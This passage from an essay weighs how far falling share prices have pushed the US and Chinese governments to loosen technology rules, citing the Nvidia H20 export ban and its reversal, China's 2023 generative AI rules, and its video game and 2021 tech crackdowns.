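Decisions about chip exports fit the theory less well. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% the next day, but the government kept the ban until July, a few days after Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. If falling shares could have forced the government to lift the ban, it should have done so in April.

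Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump also allowed exports of a stronger chip, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue, and said the decision would protect national security and create American jobs. These are commercial reasons, so Nvidia's interests clearly had some influence. But Nvidia lobbied for both changes, and its chief executive could make the company's case to the president in person without a fall in its share price.

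In China, officials have also presented light rules as good for development. The internet regulator published strict draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, when the economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, published in July, asked them to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. It also stated the principle of giving development and security equal weight. These changes don't show that share prices played a part, since companies and researchers had also objected to the draft.

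In a September post, Trump claimed that Xi had promised not to obstruct AI, but Stan noted that Trump gave no source.

The Chinese government has sometimes been willing to make its most valuable technology companies worse off to build a domestic chip industry. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly concluded that domestic chips were good enough and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, although the companies wanted it.

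The best Chinese evidence of investors changing a technology rule comes from video games. On 22 December 2023 a regulator published draft limits on how games could encourage players to spend money. Tencent's shares fell 12% that day, and its competitor NetEase's fell about 25%. The next day the regulator promised to study the objections, and in January the draft disappeared from its website. The fall in share prices outweighed the harm to customers, many of them young.

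China's government had been much more stubborn in 2021, when it fined the country's internet companies, banned for-profit school tutoring and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after its American listing. Investors lost more than $1 trillion. The government kept going until March 2022, when a senior economic committee promised market-friendly policies and Hong Kong's index of technology shares rose 22% in a day. By then the government faced weakening growth and a troubled property market as well as falling share prices.
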